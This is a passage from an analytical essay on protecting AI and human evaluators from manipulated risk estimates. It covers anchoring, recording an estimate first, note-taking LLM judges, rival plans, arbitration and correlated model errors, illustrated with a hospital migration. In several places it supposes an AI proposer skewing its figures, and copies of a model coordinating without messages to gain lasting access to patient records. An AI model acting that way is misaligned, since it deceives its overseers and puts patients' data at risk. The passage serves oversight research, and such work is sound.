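The result for targets has some later support, since the flat sellers described above also made higher counteroffers after writing about their target price. But the benefit of moving first almost vanished when Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for unpublished studies, and a small advantage is easy to cancel. The experiments also concern who moves first, which matters less for an AI proposer than how extreme its figure is.

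An evaluator who receives a request for £80,000 could consider what the proposer would do if she refused, the least it would accept (its reservation price), and what she had hoped to spend. Only the last of these, her own target, is easy to apply to a stated risk, because a risk has no reservation price.

A more general method is to look for reasons why the figure is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried this on 60 mechanics and car dealers. An experimenter arrived with a ten-year-old Opel, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what it was worth. Before half of the experts answered, he added that a friend thought his price was too low (or too high) and asked what argued against it. The table gives the average valuations in marks:

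| Price the experimenter suggested | No counterarguments | After counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |

The gap between the rows shrank from 1,043 marks to 347. The suggested prices were 2,200 marks apart, so the anchoring weight fell from about 0.47 to 0.16. The same proportional cut would reduce the weight of 0.4 in the hospital example to about 0.13, and the riskiest plan that can pass would fall from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent.

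But each average comes from only 15 people, and the friend's remark was a second opinion that could have changed the experts' estimates by itself. The experts also found about half as many arguments against the low price as against the high one, probably because the low price was close to what they thought the car was worth. Counterarguments would be similarly hard to find if a proposer kept its figure believable.

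A second study in the same paper is less encouraging. In it, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing supposedly random anchors of 20 or 80 per cent. Listing arguments moved the estimates in the direction of the arguments, but it did not significantly shrink the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors. If that is how the method works, listing dangers adds some points to the evaluator's estimate and leaves w unchanged. A proposer could offset these points by stating a lower figure, and they would count against an honest proposer too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer themselves warn that considering the opposite can distort an initially accurate judgment.

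The method is also based on selective accessibility, because it is meant to bring the neglected facts back to mind. That explanation is disputed, and the factory experiment contradicted part of it. The method might still work for some other reason. Chapman and Johnson had already found in 1999 that listing a reason against an anchor removed its effect on election forecasts. A brief search found no independent replication of the car experiment.

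### Recording an estimate first

An evaluator who argues against the 2 per cent still uses that figure as her starting point. An independent estimate avoids this, because she records her own number before she sees the proposer's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI system that flagged those it classified as present. Eleven saw the flags from the start. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then change it.

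| | Flags shown at once | Flags shown after a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which experts seldom disagree.

Judging first made the radiologists less dependent on the AI, which had both good and bad effects. The differences were small, and with so few participants, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists examined them more closely anyway. Judging first did not take noticeably longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

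The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their first judgment. An evaluator who has already written down an estimate of 12 per cent may therefore dismiss a proposer's honest estimate of 7 per cent.

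Other experts have moved much further from their own estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample both on their own and with an AI system's suggestion. On average, they moved about half way from their own figure to the AI's (a weight of 0.51), and further under time pressure. With a weight of 0.51, the riskiest plan the hospital's evaluator could approve would carry a risk of about 13.1 per cent, higher than the original 12.4, so recording an estimate does not protect her if she can then freely abandon it.

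The evaluator records her estimate, s, before she sees the proposer's case, and revises it afterwards. If the hospital requires both estimates to be at or below the threshold t, the highest s that can pass returns from t + wc to t. In the earlier example, the proposer's 7 per cent still lowers her estimate from 12 to 10, but the plan fails on the recorded 12. The rule also stops the proposer from resubmitting the same plan with new first lines until one works, provided the recorded estimate stands until the plan's steps change.

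This is the strictest possible limit on revision, and under it she would have to reject any good plan whose merits she missed at first. The hospital could relax this limit by letting her reopen the record for a fact that somebody has checked, such as the supplier's contract to keep deleted tables for 30 days, but never for the proposer's estimate alone.

Two medical trials suggest how much accuracy evaluators lose by working independently when the advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and an AI system based on GPT-4. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85 per cent. Those who first answered alone averaged 75 per cent before consulting it and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between 85 and 82 per cent could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI from the start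 did significantly better, by 8.9 points. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors with AI help had the correct diagnosis among their top three answers in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for doctors without it. The AI seldom led doctors to abandon a correct first answer.

The AI systems in these trials had nothing to gain from a particular diagnosis. The trials therefore show what an evaluator might lose by keeping her own estimate, but not how much she would gain by keeping it when a proposer skews its figures.

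### Language-model judges that write notes first

Telling an AI evaluator to judge independently may achieve little if it has already been given the proposer's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case before considering those answers. Even so, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in its own list in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 per cent when it was not given them. The comparison covers only 58 cases, and the researchers decided to make it after noticing the pattern. But the precaution it suggests is easy to take, because a hospital's software can withhold the proposer's answer until the model has returned its own.

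Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, without giving a verdict. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

The researchers tested Proof-Before-Preference on five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries with the same content, so labels describing the kind of system that produced them were no guide to quality. The researchers showed the judges false labels and then corrected the labels. After the correction, the judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts under ordinary instructions, compared with 5 to 22 per cent under Proof-Before-Preference. Rewriting one summary in a more confident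 tone moved 4 to 11 per cent of verdicts towards it under ordinary instructions and at most 2 per cent under the procedure. The confident tone had more effect when judges reasoned through the criteria without fixed notes, moving 8 to 14 per cent of verdicts.

Part of this stability may come from ties. With ordinary instructions and no labels, the judges almost never called two equivalent summaries equal, but under Proof-Before-Preference they did so 82 to 94 per cent of the time. A tie is the right answer for equivalent summaries, but the hospital's evaluator has to approve or refuse. The judges could also see the labels while they wrote their notes, so the procedure commits them to their evidence early but does not make the assessment blind.

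Newer and larger models did worse with a similar procedure. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) collected 24,000 judgments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on pairs of answers that people had already compared. In one version, the model wrote notes on both answers and then had to choose between them using only the notes. In another, it assessed each answer separately and then compared the two assessments.

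| How the model judged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people | GPT-5 agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Notes and verdict together, answers visible | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Verdict from notes alone | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate assessments, then comparison | 67.3% | 69.2% |

Verdicts from notes alone also changed more often when the answers swapped places. The harm came from replacing the answers with the notes, probably because the model could no longer check what it had left out. Taking notes did no harm by itself. Nobody was trying to mislead the judges in this experiment, so it shows the procedure's drawbacks but not whether it protects against deception. For the hospital, the result suggests that an AI evaluator should commit to its notes and its estimate but still see the full plan when it decides.

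### What a rival plan changes

A recorded estimate does not protect the evaluator from agenda control. In the earlier budget example, the evaluator wants to spend £50,000 but will accept up to £80,000, because refusing leaves her with £20,000.

Suppose she can also choose a rival plan for £60,000, which is £10,000 from her ideal. She will now reject anything further away than that, so the most the proposer can get falls from £80,000 to £60,000. In general, the proposer can go as far above her ideal as her best alternative lies from it:

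| Rival plan | Her best alternative | Most the proposer can get |
|---|---|---|
| None | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| £90,000 | £20,000 | £80,000 |
| £35,000 | £35,000 | £65,000 |
| £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| £50,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 |

The £60,000 rival also removes what the proposer could gain by anchoring the evaluator's ideal. Without a rival plan, moving her ideal from £50,000 to £52,400 raised the most she would accept to £84,800. With the rival, she still won't pay more than £60,000, because the rival is cheaper than any plan above that and closer to what she wants. A rival helps her most when refusal would be very harmful. If refusing left the hospital with no budget, the same plan would lower her limit from £100,000 to £60,000.

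The £90,000 rival is useless because it leaves the limit at £80,000. It could even do harm, because it makes that figure look moderate, much as a decoy or an extreme third option does. A proposer that could choose its own competition would choose a rival like this one, so someone else should commission the rival, and whoever writes it should benefit only if the evaluator picks it.

The rival plan needs an author who has not seen the original proposal. If an author who would have asked for £60,000 first reads a request for £80,000 and gives it a weight of 0.4, the rival plan's price will be £68,000, and the limit will rise with it. The author may also copy the proposal's structure, as the AI system in Everett and colleagues' trial seems to have copied the doctors' diagnoses. The hospital might then get a second plan that also includes lasting access to patient records, and the evaluator would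 have no reason to suspect that a migration is possible without it.

The evaluator should wait until all the plans have arrived and then compare them. AI assistants in a simulated market often took the first proposal without waiting for a better one, and Singh's models agreed with people least when they assessed answers separately. Comparison also exposes padding. A migration with a 12 per cent risk may look acceptable alone if the proposer has anchored the evaluator's estimate, but an evaluator who also sees a similar plan with a 9 per cent risk can ask why the first plan needs its extra step.

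### Making proposers compete

Arbitration can use competition to restrain the figures each side proposes. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may award any amount. If awards tend to fall between the two sides' demands, each side gains by demanding more. Under final-offer arbitration, which Stevens discussed in 1966, the arbitrator must choose one side's final figure without changing it. A side that exaggerates risks losing to a more reasonable opponent.

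Farber and Bazerman, in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested a model of conventional and final-offer arbitration with practising arbitrators, who decided 25 hypothetical cases. In conventional arbitration, the award combined what the arbitrator thought appropriate with what the parties had offered, much like the formula for the anchored evaluator. Under final-offer rules, arbitrators chose the offer closest to the award they thought appropriate. Their idea of an appropriate award was much the same under both systems.

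The final-offer rule limits exaggeration but doesn't make the two sides agree. Suppose the proposer and a rival both know that the evaluator's preferred budget lies somewhere between £40,000 and £60,000, with every value equally likely, and the rival asks for £40,000:

| Proposer's request | Chance that she picks it | Average budget |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 75% | £47,500 |
| £60,000 | 50% | £50,000 |
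| £80,000 | 0% | £40,000 |

If the proposer wants the largest average budget, it asks for £60,000. A rival that wants the smallest asks for £40,000, so the two stay £20,000 apart. Farber showed in 1980 that final offers can remain apart like this. The less the parties know about the arbitrator's view, the further apart they stay, so an evaluator who kept her preferred budget secret would encourage bolder requests. A proposer that gets nothing when it loses has more reason for restraint than a party to arbitration, who still receives the other side's figure. In this example, such a proposer would do best by asking for just over £40,000.

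Real negotiators may be too confident for this to work as intended. In an experiment by Neale and Bazerman (1983), negotiators put the chance that their own final offer would win at 68 per cent on average, although only one side can win. Most of the other evidence concerns how often the parties settle without an arbitrator, not how extreme their demands are, and it is mixed. In the laboratory study *A comparison of conventional, final offer, and combined arbitration for dispute resolution*, disputes were least common under conventional arbitration and most common under a hybrid that, in theory, should have brought the offers together.

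Final-offer rules also work only if the parties want opposite things. Two proposers competing to run the migration would both want the evaluator to think the risk is low, so choosing between their figures could push her estimate further down. She would do better to let each one criticise the other's plan, or to hear from a critic rewarded for finding real dangers. The mock-jury experiments suggest that a critic's counter-anchor helps against a moderate figure but does little against an extreme one.

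### Rivals that make the same mistakes

If the hospital buys its proposer, its rival and its evaluator from the same developer, all three may overlook the same danger. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two AI evaluators each accept 20 per cent of false claims, such as that a certain step is reversible. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one of their methods, the figure rises to 9.8 per cent. Choosing the second model from a different family lowers the correlation to about 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the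 original correlation but using two models that each accept only 15 per cent of false claims lowers shared errors to 6.8 per cent, so in this example using more accurate evaluators helps more than using evaluators from different families.

Their measurements support that conclusion. They tested 15 open models with simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. Mixing families always lowered the correlation, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

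Adding more models also provides limited independent information, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judging models carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

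Progress in AI may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had been guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves. A proposer might therefore have an advantage with an evaluator similar to it, even before it states a figure.

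The hospital can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. It can ask two models separately whether a step can be undone and, in another session, whether it can't be undone. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this kind of check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. It misses cases in which both models answer the two questions consistently but wrongly.

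These studies measure mistakes, but misaligned proposers could also coordinate. Two copies of a model that both aim to get lasting access to patient records might each include it in their plans without exchanging a message. The evaluator would then see two independently written plans that seem to confirm that the access is necessary. None of these experiments tested whether proposers do this. A plan from a person, or the database supplier's standard procedure, would be a better safeguard than a plan from a third model, because its author is less likely to share the models' aims.

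### When the protection is worth its cost

An evaluator's own estimate helps her less when she understands less than the proposer. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models and found that it underrated those more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. It overrated weaker models, whose mistakes it often shared. If a plan must pass on both estimates, the evaluator would similarly refuse many good plans from a more capable proposer. The hospital would still be safe from strategic anchors, but it would lose much of the benefit of using a capable system. This may be less of a problem when she compares rival plans, because finding the important difference between two plans can be easier than estimating the risk of either one.

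Some ways of keeping an evaluator independent take much more work than others. A human evaluator has to read the plan anyway, so writing down an estimate first adds little work. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before consulting the AI, compared with 631 when they had it from the start. For models, separate stages add more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 1,300 tokens (short pieces of text) per judgment in Singh's ordinary comparison, 4,200 when it judged from notes and 6,800 when it assessed the answers separately. A complete rival plan takes the most work because somebody has to do the proposer's job again.

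A good rival proposal for the yearly budget could save the hospital £20,000, so paying £5,000 for one would be sensible if the chance of that saving were better than one in four. Paying that much for a rival to a £500 software licence would not be sensible. Money matters less when a decision is hard to reverse or gives an AI system lasting access, as the migration might. The hospital should commission a rival for those decisions even if the original proposal looks good, since a strategic anchor would make it look good.

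Between these extremes, the hospital could collect several cheap independent estimates of each plan and pay for a rival plan when the estimates differ widely from each other or from the proposer's figure. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests a similar method for marking exams, in which a committee of models marks each answer without seeing the official mark scheme and people examine the answers on which the models disagree most. Models that share an error will agree with each other, so the hospital should also commission rivals for a few plans picked at random.
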